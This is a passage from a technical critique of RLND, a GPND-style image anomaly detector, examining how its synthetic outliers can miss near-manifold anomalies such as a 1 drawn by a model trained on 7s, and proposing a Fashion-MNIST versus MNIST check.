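The robust prior includes an explicit assumption about anomalies. Its synthetic outliers are training images displaced at right angles to the manifold, along the line of their own reconstruction error. They cover exaggerated versions of the model's existing errors, such as extra grain or a badly blurred stroke, but not a different object that the model reconstructs well.

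A decoder trained on 7s might draw a passable 1 by shrinking the horizontal bar. That 1 would lie close to the manifold, but in a region with few or no training images. Every synthetic outlier starts from the projection of a real training image, so the penalty never lowers the likelihood there.

Almohsen and colleagues expect their model to suffer less from such outliers because its likelihood also includes the density of the latent position, but the distance term easily outweighs that density. If the 1 lies 2 units from the manifold and the threshold is 4.8, the detector would reject it only if its latent vector were about 37 units from the centre of a standard normal distribution, where a typical vector is 4 units away. Even with an exponent one fifth as large, the vector would have to be 16 units away.

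One remedy would be to decode latent vectors from sparsely populated regions and add the results to the synthetic outliers. But some of these would be unusual but genuine 7s, which the penalty would train the detector to reject. Generated images of other objects, like those RODEO uses, would cover more anomalies, but they depend on a large pretrained model and on someone's choice of what to generate.

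RLND's clean AUROC of 0.993 on MNIST shows that it detects most other digits without such additions. But this is an average, so it could hide weak results for pairs that look alike, such as 1 and 7. All of RLND's published outliers come from the same dataset as its inliers. The original GPND usually scored cropped LSUN scenes as more normal than its CIFAR-10 inliers, so models of this family can get the ranking wrong without any attack. An easy first check would be to train RLND on Fashion-MNIST and score MNIST digits, which are the same size as the clothing images and were assigned higher likelihoods by Glow.
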